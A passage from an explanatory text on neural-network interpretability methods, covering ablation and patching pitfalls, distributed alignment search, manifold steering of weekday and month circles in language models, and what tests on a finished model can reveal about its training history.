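Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. The researchers also tested a simpler circuit, without the backups and the heads that work against the correct name. With nothing removed, its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but random sampling showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Both circuits failed the one-by-one search, so the 26 heads don't fully explain even this narrow task.

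### The choice of replacement

Mean ablation removes only what varies within the reference set. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would still encode the repetition. The researchers therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. They also averaged separately for each template, because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. With a different reference set, the same procedure would have measured the importance of different information.

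An average can also be a value the network never produces. If a head writes +1 when the repeated name comes first and −1 when it comes second, and both cases are equally common, its mean is 0. Later layers have never received 0 from this head, so their response may reveal little about how the network normally works. Resampling supplies a value that does occur, but that value may be inconsistent with the rest of the run. For example, one head may signal "first" while three others still signal "second".

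A researcher can reduce these problems by patching between prompts that differ in one detail, comparing patched activations with ordinary ones, and repeating the experiment with another kind of ablation. If zero ablation breaks a behaviour but mean ablation doesn't, the behaviour probably depends more on the component's constant output than on any information it carries.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated a further risk of swapping part of an activation, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ varies with the input but has a weight of 0, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so x reaches the output only through h₃.

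The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores h₃. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch transfers the difference between the inputs from h₁ into h₂, a route that no ordinary input uses, yet by this test v stores the input.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix reduces their activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the layer-8 MLP, where the original IOI analysis had found no significant contribution. Patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but the reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction with no downstream effect. Patching the entire MLP activation raised the logit difference by 8%.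 For the residual-stream direction, the corresponding reductions were 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that the patch reversed the average preference between the names.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They consider such directions ordinary in distributed representations, since the space that a network's inputs fill need not line up with the space that later layers read. They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. Applied to h₃ in the small network, it leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this direction gives 1.8, while the full patch gives 5. But the patching equation requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the direction to that length gives exactly 5, so h₃ passes. The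 rescaled remainder of v also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output.

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is too small. The MLP direction flipped the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they routinely see much higher IIA, including about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. They take 4.2% to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share the position signal, so a single one that moves the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Their comparison with the whole-MLP patch is harder to dismiss, because a defender of the MLP direction would have to suppose that the layer holds a second representation of the position that cancels the first in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely,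 especially since they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

This is a reason to patch the whole component as well as the subspace, and to identify which components write to the direction and which read from it. Searching for a subspace in the residual stream is safer than searching inside an MLP, because everything that earlier layers send forward at that position must pass through the residual stream.

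### More than one explanation

Several explanations of a network can pass even exact tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every circuit. In one, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exactly one of A and B", they found 85 different subnetworks that each did the whole task perfectly alone. Each subnetwork could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also searched the activations for the variables of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, in a total of 159 different places.

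Part of the reason is that the researcher has to choose which of a neuron's activations count as true. Suppose a neuron outputs A + B, which is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. If the researcher counts everything above 0.5 as true, the neuron computes "A or B". With a threshold of 1.5, it computes "A and B". Either interpretation is valid as long as the gates assigned to the other neurons are consistent with it.

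As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates, but didn't make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models trained on varied data may behave differently, but they want evidence that the problem disappears at scale. They also consider a pragmatic reply, that having several explanations is harmless if each lets researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. That is enough for someone who wants to edit the model, but a researcher can't explain why training produced one algorithm when the tests fit two. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve this either, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm. A stricter test would also require a causal justification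 for every part that the explanation leaves out.

The problem is worse when the search is flexible. DAS looks for straight directions, but the definition behind it allows any invertible map φ. A researcher can compute φ(h), swap some of its coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such map matches the two under fairly mild conditions. One main condition is that different inputs give different activations, so φ can act as a lookup table and place whatever variable the algorithm needs in the chosen coordinates. The other is that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it, so φ⁻¹ can send every swapped combination to an activation with the required output. Because φ then contains the algorithm,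 the network only has to keep different inputs distinct.

In practice, with flexible maps, an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The method also found alignments in two small trained models that had never learned the task. Powerful probes have the same problem.

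The theorem does not apply when φ is restricted to linear maps, and this restriction made IIA follow the model's real performance more closely. However, it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Testing on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy fell sharply. The residual-stream direction for IOI passed such a test, though Makelov and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit when its training prompts contain few names. Running the same search on an untrained network is another useful baseline.

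### What a clean result establishes

Suppose mean-ablating the S-Inhibition heads lowers the logit difference on new prompts, resampling does the same, and ablating other heads from those layers has little effect. This would be good evidence that GPT-2 small uses these heads to choose between the names on prompts of this kind. It wouldn't show that the heads are the only mechanism for the task, or that they do the same job in ordinary text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses requests, a researcher may claim that effect under the tested conditions. The researcher would need further evidence to call the activation the refusal mechanism, or to expect the effect to hold for new attacks on the model.

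Finding no effect after removing part of the network is weaker evidence than finding one, because another part may have compensated for the loss. The latent-reasoning study therefore needed its patching experiment as well as its removal test.

The IOI researchers suggest that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. The knockout showed that the backups exist and what they do, but not why they developed. A model trained without dropout might have developed them too.

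## What does moving a representation along its geometry show?

Ablation and patching can show that a network needs a representation. Many representations have an internal arrangement, such as the circular order of the days of the week, and these methods don't test whether the arrangement matters. Suppose a researcher removes the plane that contains the circle, and the model can no longer answer questions about days of the week. Later layers evidently need something in that plane, but they may need only seven distinguishable points, and might work just as well if the days were in alphabetical order around the circle.

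A geometry intervention tests how an activation's position affects the model's output by moving it to a chosen point on or off the manifold. For example, researchers can test whether rotating an activation a seventh of a turn around the weekday circle changes answers about Monday into answers about Tuesday, or whether its distance from the centre matters. Patching, including distributed alignment search (DAS), copies values from another run, but in a geometry intervention the researcher calculates the new value and may choose one that no input has ever produced. Mean ablation is a crude case of this, since it would move every activation in the weekday plane to the middle of the circle, where no day lies.

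### Straight lines and fitted curves

The usual way to move an activation is linear steering. The researcher averages the activations for Monday to get h₀ and those for Thursday to get h₁, and then sets the activation to points on the line between them:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

Here t runs from 0 to 1. On a circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced days, Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a turn apart, so the point halfway between them is cos(3π/7) ≈ 0.22 from the centre. The straight path misses Tuesday and Wednesday, which lie on the circle, and crosses a region where ordinary inputs produce no activations. The later layers were trained on activations outside this region, so their output here may not be sensible.

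Manifold steering follows a curve instead. The researcher fits a function s that passes through the average for each day, with Monday at s(0), Tuesday at s(1) and so on, and interpolates the coordinate u instead of the activation:

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

The curve is usually a cubic spline, which joins cubic pieces smoothly at the averages. For weekdays, the researcher joins the ends of the curve to form a loop. Halfway along the curve from Monday to Thursday, u is 1.5 and the activation is still about as far from the centre as it is for any real day.

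### The circle at the weekday token

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday and month circles while looking for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates cannot split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, y must be 0 where x is 1. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover such a feature with many similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from the weekday and month groups formed circles in calendar order.

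Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 weekday and 143 month problems right. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

In the two models that could do the task, they intervened on the activation at the weekday token. A linear probe P, fitted to the five largest principal components, maps this activation to a point on a circle,

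circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. To change the day to α′, they wrote the new point into the activation and set everything else to its average h̄ over the prompts. In slightly adapted notation,

h′ = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWh̄)

where W holds the five principal directions and P⁺ converts circle coordinates back into principal components. With everything else at its average, no other part of that activation could supply the original day. In early layers, writing these two numbers shifted the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation from a run on the other day. It usually worked better than patching all five components and leaving the rest alone, perhaps because the untouched part still carried the old day.

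Engels and colleagues then tried points off the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2. Mistral's top answer depended on the angle. But a top answer has to be one of seven days, so the top answers would divide the map into sectors whether or not the model represents anything between the days. To look for evidence that it does, they used phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the first shifted the activation towards Sunday and the second towards Tuesday, as if the circle were a continuous scale of time. This result is observational, because they did not test whether the shifts affect the output.

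The interventions support the claim that two circle coordinates are enough for the later layers to identify the day in the prompt. They don't establish the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, because a later layer could read the day from its angle and do the arithmetic in another format.

### Steering the answer

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared linear and manifold steering in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation in layer 28 of 32 at the last token, where the model is about to produce the answer. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a spline through the averages.

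They also fitted a curve to the outputs. When the answer is Friday, the model gives Friday most of the probability and Thursday and Saturday much of the rest, so the output distributions form a loop, as the activations do. Distances along the activation loop correlated with distances along the output loop at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output loop, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

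Then they steered between every pair of values in 50 steps. Along the fitted curve, probability moved from each day to its neighbour in order. Along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, which they call teleportation, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day. To score a path, they averaged the distance from each output p to the nearest point q on the curve of natural outputs, using

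d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. They call the average the path's energy.

A second experiment worked in the opposite direction. The researchers started from a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. They then measured how closely those activations followed the activation curve, using R², where 1 would be a perfect match.

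| Task | Energy, fitted curve | Energy, straight line | R², optimised path | R², straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The fitted curve's advantage is large and consistent, and it extends to two-dimensional structures. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the nodes of a five-by-five grid and showed the model a random walk over them, from which it inferred the layout. Steering along one coordinate of a fitted surface moved the model's prediction across the grid in one direction and barely changed its position in the other. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while linear steering blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination.

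The word "natural" needs some care, however, because no question in the task has an answer halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Both splines are interpolations there, so a low energy at that point means the output resembles an interpolated mixture of Monday and Tuesday answers. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, add that the researcher has to supply the labels, order the points and decide to close the curve. They claim that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold exists, not that any model contains a true one. Their own method learns a geometry from differences between output distributions, without labelled prompts or a prescribed shape. It kept outputs closer to the natural curve than the spline did for weekdays and months, but did worse for letters and ages.

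The tasks also favour the hypothesis. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the expected outputs are the concepts themselves, so the geometry appears directly in the answers. They also acknowledge that none of their experiments manipulates an intermediate step of a computation.

### Adding in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B adds by rotating activations around a circle and found that it uses a different method. With weekdays on a circle, for example, adding three days would be a three-sevenths turn. The hypothesis was reasonable because small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic do compute with circles. The paper appeared in the same month as the steering study and shares some authors with it.

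When asked what month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues located the addition using DAS at the last token. Just before layer 18's MLP, they could swap the starting month or the offset separately and get the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. After that MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the variable that represents the answer began to work. They found much the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

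Probes found the month circle at the word "August" throughout the model, but at the last token they couldn't find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs. A failed probe is weak evidence that the circle is absent, so the patching tests matter more here.

For the first test, they ran "6+8=" and copied the part of the activation that holds the answer into a question about months. If the months task uses ordinary numbers at this stage, the model should now answer "February" whatever the question was. The patch produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention.

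The reverse test gives stronger evidence. The researchers copied the activation carrying the answer to "six months after August" into an arithmetic prompt, and the model tended to output 14. On a month circle, 9 and 21 would be the same point, September. But after patching, questions with those two sums led the model to output different numbers, so the patched activation must still have distinguished them. The intervention produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never raised the probability of a month. The researchers also counted answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. They suspect that the model never needs to represent the hundreds place for calendar sums. When the model got a question like "twenty months after October" wrong, 63% of interventions showed that it had still computed the correct sum, in this case 30. Its mistake often came later, when it converted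 the sum to a month.

The sums do have a circular representation, but with other periods. For a period T, the model places a number n at the angle 2πn/T, and Feucht and colleagues could reliably recover the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share an angle of 144°. With T = 20, the numbers 4 and 24 still share an angle, now 72°, but 14 is at 252°. With T = 50, all three have different angles. Using probes for these angles trained only on ordinary addition, the researchers could steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering needed ten times the normal radius, which suggests that these features alone may not fully control the later layers.

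In the MLP of layer 18, 28 neurons write most strongly to the part of the activation that holds the sum. They make up about 0.2% of that MLP and include almost all the neurons the researchers identified for the calendar tasks. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24% when the researchers set these 28 neurons to zero, but only to 86% when they set all the other neurons in the MLP to zero.

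These results come from one model and from questions that add an offset. Counting backwards may work differently, and Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the model converts 14 to February. Still, the results help reconcile the two earlier studies, at least if Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B work similarly. Engels and colleagues manipulated a circle that represents the day or month in the question, while Wurgaft and colleagues steered along a circle that represents the answer, ten layers after the addition. A researcher can control the output by moving along either circle, even though the model doesn't add by moving around one.

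### What lies between the days

Neither study had established whether the model ever uses the arcs between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim addressed this question in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They built the weekday ring from averages and a closed spline, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but steered at the weekday token in layer 2. Most of their sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", don't require the model to name a day next, which might itself force a choice among seven values.

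Equal movements around the ring had unequal effects on the output, which hardly changed near a weekday and changed quickly between two weekdays, giving a staircase with seven steps. Gupta and colleagues also computed how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. For changes along the ring, the effect in Llama was 3.71 times as large between the days as at them. The ratio was 6.68 in Mistral 7B but only 1.34 in GPT-2 XL. Points inside and outside the ring showed the same pattern in Llama, with seven insensitive strips extending outward from the centre. Averaged over all directions of change, the ratios fell to 1.12 in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL.

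The staircase makes it doubtful that the arcs represent anything. The researchers tested two things they might represent, starting with time of day. If the angle tracked time continuously, midnight would lie about halfway between two days. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so late-night times should shift the angle by 22 to 30 degrees. Gupta and colleagues found shifts in the expected direction, as Engels and colleagues had, but of at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation with clock time lay outside the weekday plane.

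A follow-up intervention used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the direction outside the ring that separates "late" from "early" changed the prediction by one to two hours. The weekday token therefore carries a representation of time that affects the model's predictions, but that representation lies outside the ring.

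The other candidate was uncertainty between two days. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inward rather than along the arc as the odds became more even. When the sentence gave two days equal weight, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the day was definite, and the activations still lined up with one day or the other. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

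In ordinary text, the arcs between weekdays might represent something nobody had thought to test. Across about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, and many seemed to lie between days. The researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven clusters. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together instead of turning them around the ring.

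The time-of-day experiment and the web text seem to be stronger evidence than the staircase. Gupta and colleagues note that nobody yet understands why networks have insensitive regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks where ordinary activations lie. The pattern also came partly from the scores for the weekday names themselves, since it weakened but didn't vanish when the researchers excluded those names from the output. And weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not carry over to something like colour.

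### Why layer 2 and layer 28 disagree

Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth transitions and Gupta and colleagues found a staircase in the same model, and Gupta and colleagues reproduced both with the same arithmetic questions. One reason for the difference is how much computation remains after the intervention. An intervention after layer 28 leaves only three layers before the activation is turned into logits, which the softmax smoothly converts to probabilities. A gradual change in the activation will therefore usually give a gradual change in the output, whatever the activation represents. An intervention after layer 2 leaves nearly thirty layers, which can enlarge some differences and shrink others.

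Small pulls towards the nearer day add up quickly over several layers. In an invented example, let u be the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and suppose each layer replaces u with 3u² − 2u³, which moves it slightly towards the nearer day. Starting from 0.3, one layer gives 0.22 and four layers give 0.005, which is practically Monday. Starting from 0.7, four layers give 0.995, or practically Tuesday. A researcher who steered just before the last layer would see a nearly smooth transition, while one who steered four layers earlier would see an abrupt step. Real layers are more complicated, but Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between days and arcs grew from layer to layer.

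The two experiments also differ in the token used for steering. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at the last token, where the answer appears, and Gupta and colleagues steered at the word that names the day. The layers at which steering works depend on the token. On the arithmetic questions, steering at the weekday token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and stopped working by layer 22, presumably because the information had already been copied to later positions. Steering at the last token had no effect before layer 18, and its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. So Gupta and colleagues changed the day in the question, before the addition that Feucht and colleagues found at layer 18, and Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer after it.

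The smooth result at layer 28 therefore fits both hypotheses, a continuous ring and seven separate states. The staircase at layer 2 doesn't quite decide between them either, because in the invented example u is continuous and the later layers make it discrete. The evidence against a continuous ring is that Gupta and colleagues found no inputs that systematically put activations on the arcs, and no effect on the predicted hour when they moved an activation there.

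### Quantities that really are continuous

An average can vary continuously, so the objection that weekdays are discrete doesn't apply to it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that produced the list. The researchers call the model's state at this point a belief about μ and σ.

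When the researchers varied a list's mean, μ, from 300 to 700 and kept σ at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying σ gave a second curve. They also trained linear probes to recognise particular values of μ. The probes changed gradually with μ, so the researchers could predict the probe for 350 from those for other values. Probes for unrelated categories, such as cats and horses, wouldn't normally behave like this. A list can also have any mean, so real inputs can fill the whole curve.

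Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change a belief in μ = 300 to one in μ = 500 by moving the activation halfway along a straight line towards μ = 700. The mean of the output reached 500, but the distribution became much too wide. Steering along a spline instead moved the mean while roughly preserving the width.

However, the model sometimes produces wide distributions without steering. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread increased and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A wide output can be a reasonable response to conflicting evidence. The activations halfway along the straight line may or may not resemble those after a switch, but whether they count as unnatural depends on which inputs the researcher used to define the curve. The steering also took place in the last layer, so like the weekday experiment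 at layer 28, it shows how activations map to outputs. It doesn't show how the model estimates a mean.

In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the geometry is part of the computation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. Its input is a sequence of tokens of varying length, with no view of the page, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. They found that the model represents this count on a curved, low-dimensional manifold. A family of sparse features covers the manifold, with each feature active for part of the range. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

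In their account, early layers add up token lengths to reach a position on the manifold. Attention heads then "twist" the manifold to estimate the distance to the end of the line. A simplified case with circles shows how a twist could measure distance. Put a count c at the angle cθ and a line width w at wθ, and let an attention head turn the first by 5θ. The dot product of the two vectors is then cos((c + 5 − w)θ), which is largest when exactly five characters remain. Heads with different turns would respond to different distances. Finally, the model arranges its estimates at right angles to one another, so that a linear boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't.

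Gurnee and colleagues tested this account with causal interventions. They also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count. These are useful evidence because they change the text without editing the activations directly, so the error can't come from pushing the network into a state that no input produces.

### Real, steerable and still not the mechanism

In the counting task, the model transforms the manifold to get its result. In the weekday task, Llama-3.1-8B has one circle for the input and one for the output, and converts to another format in between. Steering alone wouldn't have revealed this difference. Moving along the weekday circle at layer 28 changes the answer in calendar order, as we would expect if the model did its arithmetic on that circle. Feucht and colleagues found the real mechanism by looking at an earlier layer and patching from a different task,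 where the base-10 and circular accounts predict different answers.

Wurgaft and colleagues hope that geometry can also narrow the search for explanations. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Wurgaft and colleagues propose using only coordinates along manifolds fitted to natural activations, which would rule out many of those maps. The spokes suggest a limit to this approach. For weekdays, natural activations determine where seven clusters lie, and the spline supplies the curve between them. A researcher who relies on a fitted manifold therefore also needs to check whether ordinary inputs produce activations between the fitted points, and to steer at more than one layer and token.

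None of these interventions explains why the circle is there. GPT-2 small has the weekday circle but does no better than chance on the weekday problems, which is evidence against the idea that models learn the circle because it helps with calendar arithmetic. Other researchers trace such circles to the statistics of the training text, and the finished model's circle looks the same under either explanation.

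## Can tests on a finished model say why training produced a representation?

Probing, ablation, patching and steering all start after training has ended, which limits what their results can reveal about training. The weekday and month circles in GPT-2 small, which the model barely uses, are one example of this problem.

### Same weights, same results

To test a finished model with architecture N and weights θ, a researcher chooses an input x, and perhaps a change u to the activations, and records a result:

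r = T(N, θ, x, u)

T stands for the test. The training history can affect r only through θ. Suppose that training runs A and B had different histories but ended in the same weights. Then for every x and u,

T(N, θ_A, x, u) = T(N, θ_B, x, u)

Tests of this kind can't give different results for A and B. If the explanation for a representation differs between the two training histories, the tests alone can't show which explanation is right. Adding an untrained network as a baseline doesn't help, because the baseline is the same for both runs.

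Two different training histories can produce the same network, as an example with two weights shows. The network outputs ax₁ + bx₂ and is trained on squared error. In history A, a starts at 0 and b happens to start at 0.5. Every training example has x₂ = 0 and a target of x₁. Training raises a to 1, but b stays at 0.5 because its gradient is proportional to x₂. In history B, both weights start at 0. The target is at first x₁ + 0.5x₂ and both inputs vary, so training reaches a = 1 and b = 0.5. The data then change to those of history A, which the network already fits, so the weights stay the same.

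Both histories end with the weights (1, 0.5). In A, b is a leftover random number, while in B the network learned it and for a time relied on it. Setting b to zero changes nothing when x₂ = 0, and for any other input it changes the output by the same amount in A and B.

Two large networks practically never end up with identical weights, and the weights may keep traces of their training history. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise text better when it appears late in training. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, it compared the probabilities they gave to training examples with the order in which those examples appeared in the original model's training. In all but six cases the two were correlated, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less.

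Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found a similar trace in activations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in sequence on six sets of questions about people with invented names. In the final model, a linear probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names not used to fit the probe.

So the same-weights argument is too strong if it means that a finished model holds no evidence about its past. But both studies needed a known training order, either to compare with the model's probabilities or to label the probe's examples. Researchers learn to recognise such traces by studying training runs. And knowing when a name appeared in training doesn't explain why training produced a direction that separates early names from late ones.

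### What a finished model can rule out

Some hypotheses about origin do make predictions about the finished model. If H₁ and H₂ are two such hypotheses, a result r multiplies the odds between them by

P(r | H₁) / P(r | H₂)

If two hypotheses give a test result the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't favour either. But suppose H₁ is "training kept this head because the model's predictions depend on it", H₂ is "the head is left over from an earlier stage of training", and ablating the head has no effect. H₁ might give this result a probability of 0.1, because backup heads could hide the damage. If H₂ gives it a probability of 0.8, the result shifts the odds by a factor of eight in favour of H₂.

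The numbers are invented, but they show why the checks for self-repair matter here. They also show that the ablation can count only against hypotheses that predict the head is useful now, not against the hypothesis that it was useful at step 5,000 and nothing has removed it since.

Damage from removing a component is limited evidence about why training produced it. Suppose one head adds 5 to some direction of the residual stream on every input, and a later head subtracts 5. Removing either head alone shifts the stream by 5 and could ruin the output, but removing both changes nothing. A network could reach this state if the earlier head was once useful and later components adjusted to its output before it stopped being useful.

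### Interpretability creationism

Naomi Saphra, a co-author of *Mechanistic?* and of the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, has argued for years that researchers should study how models develop. In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, she gave that name to the habit of looking only at the final model. She writes that people readily invent a purpose for any trait they find, and that without the history it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. She doesn't claim that gradient descent is a form of biological evolution. She also concedes that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron activates for a certain property, and that causal claims need interventions even when a researcher has watched all of training.

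Her main example comes from a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs whose swirls and speckles differ from mother to mother. European scientists assumed these markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that the markings let a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests.

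Later evidence that parasites caused the markings was better than the look of the eggs. The markings are more individual on the eggs of the parasites' favourite hosts than on those of other nesting birds. Egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where parasitism has a longer history, than in Europe or North America. And when a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs lose their markings over many generations. An ornithologist who reached such an island soon after the birds did would find elaborate eggs but no parasites. Tests there would show no use for the markings against parasites, even though parasites are the reason the markings exist.

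The same can happen in a network when a structure remains after it stops being useful. Saphra compares such structures to the human tailbone. She thinks an attention head could lose its function and still be so entangled with other components that removing it does harm, as with the head that adds 5.

Other structures were never useful. Biologists call a trait that arose as a side effect a spandrel, and the human chin may be one. In neural networks, neurons that respond to several unrelated features may be spandrels. They are usually explained by a layer having more features to represent than neurons, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes models in which some neurons served several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random initial weights had placed several features near the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that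 favours sparse activations then preserved the arrangement. A researcher couldn't tell from the neuron's responses alone whether a shortage of neurons or the initial weights had caused them.

A pattern in a model's representations can also reflect statistics of the training data. Words that are close in a sentence's grammatical structure often have similar representations in a language model, but this doesn't necessarily show that the model parses sentences. Saphra points out that "football" and "match" also occur together far more often than "football" and "uncle". That frequency alone could make the representations of "football" and "match" similar, whether or not the model parses sentences.

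Finally, a network may need a structure only while it is learning. Similarly, webbing that let an animal's ancestors glide may have been a necessary step towards wings. The structure may have disappeared by the end of training, leaving a researcher nothing to ablate. If it remains, ablating it may have little effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it never mattered.

### The case of class-selective neurons

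Image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to everything else. These neurons attracted researchers because their role seems clear from what they respond to. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mentions two influential findings: a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a text-prediction network, and recognisable features in neurons throughout an image classifier. It was natural to suppose that a network uses its cat neurons to recognise cats.

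Researchers measure the preference with a selectivity index. If μ_max is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all other classes, then

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A neuron whose average response is 3 for cats and 1 for all other classes scores 0.5. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, each filter counts as one neuron, and its response is averaged over the image.

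*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested whether selective neurons matter more than others by setting neurons to zero one at a time and measuring how much the test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection, removing selective neurons was again no worse than removing others.

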